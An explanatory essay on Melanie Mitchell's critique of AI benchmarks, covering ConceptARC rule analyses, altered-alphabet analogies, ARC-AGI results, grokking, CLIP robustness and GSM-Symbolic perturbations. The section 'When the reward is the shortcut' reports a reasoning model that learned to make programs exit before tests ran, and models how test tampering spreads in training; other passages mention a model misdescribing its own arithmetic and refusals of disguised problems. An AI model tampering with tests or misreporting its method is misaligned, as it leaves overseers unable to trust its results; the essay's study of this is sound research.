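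## What does Melanie Mitchell argue, and how well does her evidence support it?

You can rarely tell from a language model's test score whether it used abstractions or heuristics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute bases a general argument about AI testing on this point. A benchmark, or fixed set of test items, measures performance, the observed score. People then infer competence, the general ability its designers meant to test. Shortcuts make this inference unreliable because they let a system score well without that ability. Mitchell therefore wants researchers to also test variations of the items and investigate how a system arrives at its answers.

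She made this case in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and in the essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the ability in question. An exam can have construct validity for people but not for machines, because examiners make assumptions about the candidates. Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that they assume no candidate has memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones.

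A test score can also understate what the test-taker knows. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months do not know that a hidden toy still exists, because they don't search for it. Later researchers argued that infants know the toy still exists but forget to search, or cannot yet coordinate the movements.

Mitchell's argument shows that a high score is not enough to establish that a system has an ability. Showing that a particular system lacks the ability requires evidence from individual tests.

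### Why abstraction and analogy?

Mitchell concentrates on abstraction and analogy because she thinks they explain how people cope with new situations. Someone who sees that a new problem is "the same thing again", although it looks different, has made an analogy, and the abstraction is what the two problems share. A shortcut can fail in these cases because it depends on a surface detail that the new problem may lack. Mitchell has worked on abstraction and analogy since the 1980s, when she and Douglas Hofstadter developed Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters.

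Mitchell's conjecture that limited memory and slow thinking push people towards abstraction has some indirect support. In the bird and hair-colour experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, networks too small to memorise the exceptions relied more on the core feature than larger networks did. But those experiments do not show why people abstract, so her conjecture remains speculative.

### Puzzles solvable from the answers alone

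In a 2021 review of research on abstraction and analogy, Mitchell described a flaw in RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight choices. Neural networks had done very well on these puzzles.

The flaw was in the wrong answers. The program that generated the puzzles made each one by changing a single property of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a large grey triangle. The eight choices might then be:

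| Choice | Size | Shade | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | grey | triangle |
| 2 | large | grey | square |
| 3 | large | grey | circle |
| 4 | large | grey | pentagon |
| 5 | small | grey | triangle |
| 6 | medium | grey | triangle |
| 7 | large | black | triangle |
| 8 | large | white | triangle |

Six of the eight answer choices are large, six are grey and five are triangles, so picking the most common value of each property gives the right answer without looking at the grid. Other researchers found that networks could learn to do this when shown only the choices. When they generated the wrong answers differently, so that the most common values no longer identified the right answer, the accuracy of networks that saw only the choices fell to about chance.

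Like hiding the premise in natural language inference, this test proves only that the benchmark offered a shortcut.

### Altered alphabets

In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver is told that the letter string abc changes to abd and must change pqrs in the same way. The expected answer is pqrt, because the last letter is replaced by the next letter of the alphabet.

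Mitchell and Martha Lewis suspected that the model depended on the familiar alphabet, so in a study published in 2025 they gave people and GPT models the same problems with an altered alphabet. If r and s trade places, the alphabet runs …p, q, s, r, t…, and pqs is a string of three neighbouring letters. The letter after s is now r, so pqs should change to pqr. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet would answer pqt. In another version, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters.

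People solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Mitchell reports a similar pattern in most of the variations she and Lewis made of two other kinds of problem, one using grids of digits and the other short stories.

Webb and colleagues replied that the altered alphabets test something besides analogy. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to count to find each letter's position, and language models of the time were poor at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people. If Webb and colleagues are right, the low scores understated GPT-4's grasp of analogy, much as the infants' failure to search in Piaget's experiments understated what they knew.

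Both findings can be right. The models were less robust than people, who solved the problems without running any code, and this matters to anyone relying on a model. But the drop in performance does not by itself show that the models failed to find the abstract rule, because they could have found it and then made mistakes applying it. To tell which happened, a researcher has to ask for the rule as well as the answer.

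### ARC and ConceptARC

Mitchell's group did this with puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule. The solver must work out the rule from a few demonstrations, each a pair of grids of coloured squares before and after the change, and then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little knowledge beyond what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

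People see the grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as text, with a digit for each colour (0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, and so on up to 9). The digits are arbitrary, and the intended rules don't depend on 2 being larger than 1.

OpenAI's o3 is a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In late 2024, an early version scored 87.5% on one hidden set of 100 puzzles, and many people took this as a sign of humanlike abstraction.

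Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published ConceptARC in 2023, a set of puzzles in the same format as ARC but simpler. It covers 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test items. Testing each concept with several puzzles makes it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one. In 2023, people did far better on ConceptARC than GPT-4 or the best programs from an earlier ARC competition.

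### One puzzle, two rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of the grid. o3 stated that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule that also fit the demonstrations: find the values that occur least often, sort them from small to large, and output the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one.

The made-up rows below show how this can happen.

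| Row | As the model reads it | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, grey, cyan | 2 5 8 | grey (5) | grey (5) |
| yellow, yellow, blue, yellow, yellow | 4 4 1 4 4 | blue (1) | blue (1) |
| brown, magenta, blue | 9 6 1 | magenta (6) | magenta (6) |
| green, yellow, orange | 3 4 7 | yellow (4) | yellow (4) |
| magenta, red, brown | 6 2 9 | red (2) | magenta (6) |

If the first three rows are the demonstrations and the fourth is the test, Claude's rule gives the right answer. The rules give different answers only in the fifth row, where every value occurs once, so Claude's rule sorts the values into 2, 6, 9 and picks 6. A person looking at colours would not consider this rule, because colours such as magenta and red have no numerical order.

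### The rules behind the answers

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) collected such rules for all 480 items. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on text and on images, with and without the option of running Python code. Each model had to state its rule in words along with its grid. The human answers and rules came from the original ConceptARC experiment, in which people saw pictures.

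The team labeled each rule by hand as "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, or "incorrect" if it did not fit them. With text input and access to Python, the rules behind the correct answers divided as follows.

| Solver | Correct grids, of all 480 | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
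|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (from pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini were therefore based on unintended or wrong rules, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

Many unintended rules used the digits, as in the row of colours. Others substituted a measurable property for a concept. In a puzzle about identifying the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. The rule worked because covered shapes tend to have squares missing, but it would fail if a thinly drawn shape lay on top. For this concept, about 71% of the models' valid rules on text were unintended. Some rules were just long, such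 as o3's five-step procedure for extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, which computed the shortest repeating unit of every row and then of the list of rows.

The published percentages show that on text, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule on about 57% of all 480 items, and Gemini on about 46%, whether or not their answers were right. o3's accuracy, however, was more than 20 points higher than Claude's. Accuracy thus overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended concept, but not how often Claude had. Claude scored lower partly because some of its correct grids were in the wrong format. Counting those grids raised its accuracy without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%.

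### Why images reversed the result

When the models received images, their accuracy collapsed, even with Python.

| Model | Correct grids from images | Intended rule from images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused two colours. Beger and colleagues attributed at least part of the trouble to such visual errors in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. Gemini's grid accuracy of 5.8% therefore understates its ability to reason about these puzzles.

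Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, propose the same explanation for ARC in general. They argue that models that work from images do worse than people mainly because they perceive the puzzles poorly, and less because they reason poorly.

The image results help Mitchell's argument because they show that asking a model for rules can raise an estimate of its ability as well as lower it.

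### Does an unintended rule matter?

A rule that fits every demonstration is a legitimate solution, since a few examples never determine a single rule. Beger and colleagues agree. The objection to such rules is that they should fail more often on new grids, which can be checked against the study's own figures.

| Rule the model stated (text, with Python) | o3's grid was right | Claude's grid was right | Gemini's grid was right |
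|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 77% | 95% |
| Unintended but valid on the demonstrations | 55% | 36% | 54% |

These percentages follow from the published breakdown of right and wrong answers. Hard puzzles probably led to both unintended rules and wrong grids, so the rules cannot explain the whole gap. But o3's grid matched its stated rule in 98% of the text cases that the team could judge. When o3 had an unintended rule and got the grid wrong, it had usually applied the rule correctly, and the rule itself caused the error. This is shortcut learning on a small scale, from three demonstrations instead of a training set.

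### Is the comparison with people fair?

People saw pictures and the models read digits, so only the models could use the order of the digits. Nobody has tested people on the digits, and some might well find the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing earlier claims of humanlike abstraction, and that those claims rested on scores from this same text format. The reply is effective against claims based on ARC scores, but it gives less support to the broader conclusion that models abstract less than people do.

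The human figure is also uncertain. The team could not classify 18.8% of the rules behind people's correct answers, because they were missing or unclear. Excluding them raises people's share of unintended or wrong rules from 7% to 9%. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, the share would be 26%, close to o3's and above Claude's. That is very unlikely, since a badly written rule may still describe the right idea. The original experiment also kept no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

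Classifying the rules also takes judgement. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on 85% of them on average, a kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Disagreement of this size could shift the percentages by a few points but would be very unlikely to turn 27% into 7%.

In a preliminary experiment in the same study, the team gave GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the public ARC puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and nothing else changed. This experiment did not rely on people or hand-sorting.

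| Puzzles | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (its harder successor) | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

A solver that treated the digits as arbitrary names for colours should not have been affected. The team concludes that models have overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. But Webb and colleagues' objection also applies here, because a model may simply find rows of punctuation harder to read. GPT-5.2 also kept most of the score it had achieved on the original puzzles, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

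### Can a stated rule be trusted?

A model's stated rule may not be how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule given with it, and on text tasks it did in 92% to 98% of cases. This rules out explanations unrelated to the answers, but it doesn't show that the model used the rule to produce the grid. Several rules often produce the same grid, and a model could find the grid one way and describe it another way.

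Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a clear example of such a mismatch. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school, instead of the less humanlike two-part method that Lindsey and colleagues had traced inside it. If models tend to describe their methods as more humanlike than they are, the ConceptARC study may have counted too few shortcuts.

The rules also varied from run to run. The team ran 48 of the items three times. The overall percentages were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of those items. A single unintended rule is therefore weak evidence about what rules a model can find.

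### The charge of human-centred bias

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often judge language models by unfair human standards. One mistake is to overlook an incidental difficulty that keeps a model from showing what it can do. Another is to deny that a model is competent merely because its method differs from a human one.

Mitchell's recent work largely avoids the first mistake. Beger and colleagues cite Millière and Rathkopf, and in their image experiment they found abilities that accuracy scores had missed. The second charge is harder to dismiss. In ConceptARC, "intended" means whatever the human designers had in mind, so an unhumanlike rule would count as unintended even if it worked on every new grid. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be desirable, for example in finding patterns in proteins. They want humanlike concepts where models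 have to work with people and explain their reasoning.

The charge is much weaker when an unintended rule gives wrong answers, as such rules did about half the time for o3 and Gemini. Human and nonhuman methods can be judged equally by how reliably they work on new cases.

### One rule, five uses

The ConceptARC study tested models from 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer ones on the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC. Someone who has understood a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid, so they asked each model to use every rule in five further ways:

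- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new example;
- repair a damaged example;
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

A model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five.

| Model | Ordinary test | All five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |
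| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |

Across the five models, the drop ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the five uses, with 58%, although its ordinary score was about the same as Claude's. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score, but on the five uses it equalled Claude and easily beat MiniMax. Models with similar ordinary scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they can use a rule.

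Some of the drop is expected because a model has to succeed at all five uses. If it succeeded 90% of the time at each use, independently, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. To measure what varied questions add, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Asking about each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they asked about a single use five times. Without the task of inventing examples, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so most of the advantage of varied questions came from that task.

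Beger and colleagues put more weight on cases where a model had written a correct program but made a mistake in another use of the rule. The wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time, which they call direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, so the figure is low almost by definition. Each question was also a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program, whereas people can normally remember how they solved a puzzle.

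The team made 50 new puzzles by hand so that no model could have trained on them. On these puzzles, the models passed all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time. The result is striking but lacks a human baseline. The team checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could fill in the ordinary test grid, and no person took the five-part test. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. The low scores show that these models were unreliable under those conditions, but not how much better a person would do.

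### Where ARC scores stand now

ARC's designers have released harder versions as models improved, and models have caught up each time. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the original format but has more complex puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 54%, best competition entry, 2024 | 88%, early o3, late 2024 |
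| ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, best competition entry, 2025 | 91.25%, best competition entry, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51%, best leading model, March 2026 | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, or 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra with extra memory, December 2026 |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2025 figure for ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December 2026 results. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Chen's score came from hidden puzzles, so memorised answers cannot explain it.

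ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than a human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The games also show how far a score can understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard conditions, and the same model scored 100% when the surrounding software carried its reasoning from move to move.

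These results weaken the suspicion that models succeed on ARC without finding general rules. A player who has never seen a game and receives no instructions has few old associations to rely on. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Zeng and colleagues had other models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that also writes and tests programs, and that reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

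When a program produces the answer, researchers don't have to wonder whether the stated rule is the one that was used. The program may still contain an unintended rule. Neither the ConceptARC study nor PotARCin covers these newer models.

### Six principles and jagged intelligence

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study babies and animals, because those scientists cannot simply ask their subjects what they understand. Her NeurIPS essay proposes six principles:

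1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits everywhere. A monkey that appears to smile is terrified.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design control experiments for alternative explanations, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans.
3. Vary the test items to see whether an ability is robust.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
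6. Study the failures, and publish negative results.

Her best illustration of the second principle comes from research on infants. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and almost all of them then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer kindness. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the infants showed no preference. One of the original researchers answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell would like to see this kind of exchange in AI, where she says reviewers tend to dismiss repeated experiments as "incremental".

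The debate about altered alphabets is a small example of what Mitchell is asking for, since critics varied the test and prompted a reply with a new control. Her later studies would benefit from the same kind of follow-up, especially by a group that gives people the digit grids and the five-part test.

*Jagged Intelligence*, published in June 2026, extends the argument beyond shortcuts. The term describes the uneven abilities of AI systems, which can solve hard problems and then fail at similar, easier ones, such as an arithmetic problem about kiwis that includes one irrelevant detail. In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at related tasks, which is why a short exam can measure a broad ability. If a model's skills are not linked in this way, even a score earned without shortcuts predicts little about its performance on related tasks. In a mild example from ConceptARC, o3 with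 text and Python beat people by 19 points on puzzles about counting but trailed them by 42 on puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture.

The essay's claim that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world ability is broader than Mitchell's own experiments can support, since they all concern small puzzles. The claim also matters less where people can check the result itself. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and a proof is valid however its author found it. Most work can't be checked this way, and Mitchell adds that jobs consist of more than separate tasks with clear answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives some support to her doubts about benchmarks. It tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark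 scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

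## Do shortcuts disappear as models grow and train longer?

Many of the networks in studies of shortcuts were small by current standards. Developers now train models for longer, on more varied data, and increasingly by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Each of these changes affects shortcuts differently.

### Longer training and grokking

A network can keep learning long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small, computer-generated tasks. Some networks got every training example right while still doing no better than chance on new ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the new ones much later in the same training run. They called this delayed improvement grokking. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before it happened.

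In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what changes inside a small transformer during this time. The transformer was trained on modular addition and eventually learned a general method, the rotation used by the "clock" algorithm. It first memorised the training examples, then built the general circuit while the memorised answers were still in place, and finally lost those answers. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on new sums became perfect only in this last phase, when the general circuit already existed. The network therefore changed gradually, even though its accuracy on new sums jumped suddenly.

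The change depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a common form, training minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once every training example is right, $L$ is close to zero and the penalty has more influence. The numbers in this experiment ran from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible sums. Memorising takes extra weight for every sum in the training set, while the rotation method costs the same however many there are. Replacing one with the other lowers the penalty without raising the loss, but only slowly, because the penalty is weak.

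In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic-like tasks. They explain grokking by the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only within a middle range, so a network that fits the data with weights that are too large generalizes only after they shrink.

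Grokking replaces memorisation, so these results don't show that more training would also replace a shortcut. If every training sum came with an extra symbol that gave the answer, a network could copy the symbol using very small weights. It would get every training example right and pass an i.i.d. test, where the symbol is still present, so neither the loss nor the penalty on large weights would favour learning to add.

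| What the network has learned | Training examples | I.i.d. test | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised list | all right | poor | Weight decay, because a list takes a lot of weight |
| A shortcut that never fails in training | all right | all right | Usually nothing, because the shortcut is simple |
| A shortcut plus memorised exceptions | all right | wrong mainly on the minority group | Weight decay, if there are enough exceptions |

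The delayed jump in accuracy also doesn't show which rule replaced the memorised list, because a network that switched from memorising to copying the symbol would produce the same curve.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) studied a case closer to shortcuts in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. They induced grokking by adding spurious dimensions to the input, and they also found it in much simpler models, including linear regression. So irrelevant inputs can delay a general solution without preventing it. But shortcut features differ from these inputs, because relying on a shortcut improves i.i.d. accuracy, while relying on an input that is also irrelevant on new examples hurts it.

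Longer training can help when the shortcut has exceptions, as in the two-feature example and some simulations of the XOR task, but it may not help if the network can easily memorise the exceptions.

### More varied data

Adding data from the same source leaves a shortcut as reliable as before, but data from a different source can weaken it. Suppose the presence of grass correctly predicts whether an animal is a cow in 90% of the photographs from one source and 40% of those from another. In an equal mixture, the prediction is correct only 65% of the time, so a network gains much less by relying on grass.

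The best-known test of this idea involves CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP was trained to match images from the web with their captions, and it was far more robust than classifiers trained on ImageNet when the style or source of the pictures changed. It differed from those classifiers in the size of its training set, its use of language, its loss function and the variety of its images, and any of these could have contributed to its robustness.

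*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separately tested possible explanations for CLIP's large gain in robustness. Training set size, captions and the loss function did not account for the gain. Switching the training data from captioned ImageNet pictures to YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that the choice of training distribution matters most and that language helps mainly by making large, varied datasets easier to assemble.

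Web data also brought new shortcuts. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Words in a web image often match its caption, so reading them helps predict the caption. Reading helps little in predicting ImageNet labels, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier would not have made this mistake. Backgrounds still caused errors. In 2024 Wang, Lin and colleagues showed that CLIP models were less reliable at recognising animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass.

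Combining sources can even create a shortcut, as it did with the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Varied data helps only if the relationship between the cue and the label varies, and adding more sources doesn't guarantee that.

### The kiwi problem

Language models learn from even more varied text, and recent ones are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes many attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this training and also makes it easy to test for shortcuts, because a researcher can change a problem's wording and still know the right answer.

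In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. In other versions, they added clauses that made the problem harder, or a detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total of $44+58+88=190$. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

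| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion weights) | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered the harder questions almost perfectly but made errors when a question included details that required no calculation. The difficulty of the arithmetic cannot explain these errors, but a shortcut of turning every number into an operation can. That shortcut usually works on ordinary school problems, where nearly every number is needed for the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models tended to treat any mention of a discount as a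 multiplication, whatever the context.

Adding the irrelevant detail lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 percentage points and o1-preview's by about 15, compared with the questions that only had new names and numbers. Training in reasoning may have helped o1-preview, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Some of the other evidence in the study is weaker. The best models score only slightly lower when the original questions are given new names and numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that this drop would not be significant under a different statistical test that other researchers prefer. At least one of the "irrelevant" details is also arguably relevant. The question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well wonder whether to leave out the donated ones.

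### Pattern matching or a faulty step?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found a more orderly process inside Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights and 80 layers. The model first drops the details of the story, then plans the operations, fills in the numbers and computes the answer.

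Probes support most of this sequence. At the position just before the answer, probes could detect words from the story, such as "ducks", with 78% accuracy in the early layers but only 53%, about chance, from layer 22 onward. The numbers needed for the calculation appeared around layer 40. Probes couldn't identify the plan, since a problem can have several correct plans, so the researchers located the planning stage by copying activity from one problem into another that needed one more operation.

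The irrelevant detail disrupted the planning stage. A small group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, responded to the extra clause. Some supported the wrong plan and others opposed it. Strengthening the opposing heads by one fixed factor corrected 51% of the failures. The model thus had an abstract procedure and a shortcut that interfered with one step of it. A model that gets the kiwi problem wrong has fragile reasoning, but it may still have a general method.

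### How newer models cope with variations

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their questions with irrelevant details, so later studies have used their own versions. Together, these studies suggest that irrelevant details mislead the best models of 2026 much less often than they misled earlier models, but that the best models still fail on particular questions.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each benchmark, but gains on some questions can offset losses on others. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, scores on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5 and 47 points for Mistral Large 3. Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and allowing more reasoning reduced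 the effect somewhat.

This instability does not look much like shortcut learning. If models had picked up a common shortcut from similar training data, the nonsense should tend to affect the same questions across models. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro. A model's answers were more likely to change, in either direction, on questions it was already unsure about.

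Other tests disguise the problem itself. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words. They told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised problems, which is a failure but not a shortcut. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

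Smaller edits still somewhat affect leading models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a general knowledge exam by about 2%, and that changes that preserve the meaning can lower a model's average score by up to about 21%. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, give an olympiad problem that GPT-5.2 solved every time in its original wording but only 60% of the time when rephrased. They chose such cases to show that misleading variants exist, so the figures don't measure how common such variants are.

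Testing a model on random variations of a problem may make it look more robust than it is. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers most likely to make a model fail and found performance drops up to five times as large as with random choices. However, they tested older open models. Some of the errors were also arithmetic mistakes, so the search may partly have found numbers that are harder to calculate with.

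Models that act as agents, using software tools over many steps, seem more fragile. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models on two sets of tasks, changing one element of each task at a time. It reports that every model did worse on both sets, and that models with the same score on the original tasks could drop by very different amounts. A change can make the task itself harder, so shortcuts may explain only part of the drop.

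### When the reward is the shortcut

Reinforcement learning can also introduce a kind of shortcut that training on fixed examples does not. A program that checks answers only approximates what the designers want. If a model finds a way to pass the check without doing the task, training reinforces that behaviour as strongly as a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose a model has two strategies for a programming task. It can try to solve the problem, which passes the tests with probability $s$, or tamper with the tests, which always passes. If it tampers with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where training adjusts $z$, the expected reward and its gradient are

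$$J = q+(1-q)s,\qquad \frac{dJ}{dz}=q(1-q)(1-s).$$

The gradient is positive whenever real attempts sometimes fail, so tampering becomes more common. Starting from 1% of attempts, with a learning rate of 1, tampering reaches half of all attempts after about 135 steps if real attempts pass 20% of the time, and after about 2,160 steps if they pass 95% of the time. The risk is therefore greatest on hard tasks. If the designers detect a fraction $c$ of the tampering and give it no reward, tampering grows only if $1-c>s$, where $s$ is the pass rate of real attempts. Catching half of the tampering is enough to stop its growth when real attempts pass 80% of the time, but not when they pass 20% of the time.

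In 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that one of the company's reasoning models, during training on programming tasks, had learned to make a program exit before all the tests had run. The training system counted this as a pass. The trick worked on many tasks, so its use spread widely until the developers noticed it and closed the loophole.

In reward hacking, the reward itself is wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent had the right reward but learned to pursue something else. Testing on new tasks won't reveal the problem if the same program scores them, because the hack gets full marks there too. The designers need a different check, such as having a person read the code.

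A reward can also fail to teach the intended skill even when the model doesn't cheat. Štefánik and colleagues removed necessary information from some olympiad problems, which made them unsolvable. On one of these problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%, because it now had to recognise that there was no answer. If a model is rewarded only for matching a known answer, it never earns a reward for saying that a problem can't be solved, so always giving a number works well in training. The researchers did not test whether training caused these failures.

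### Proofs that nobody had written before

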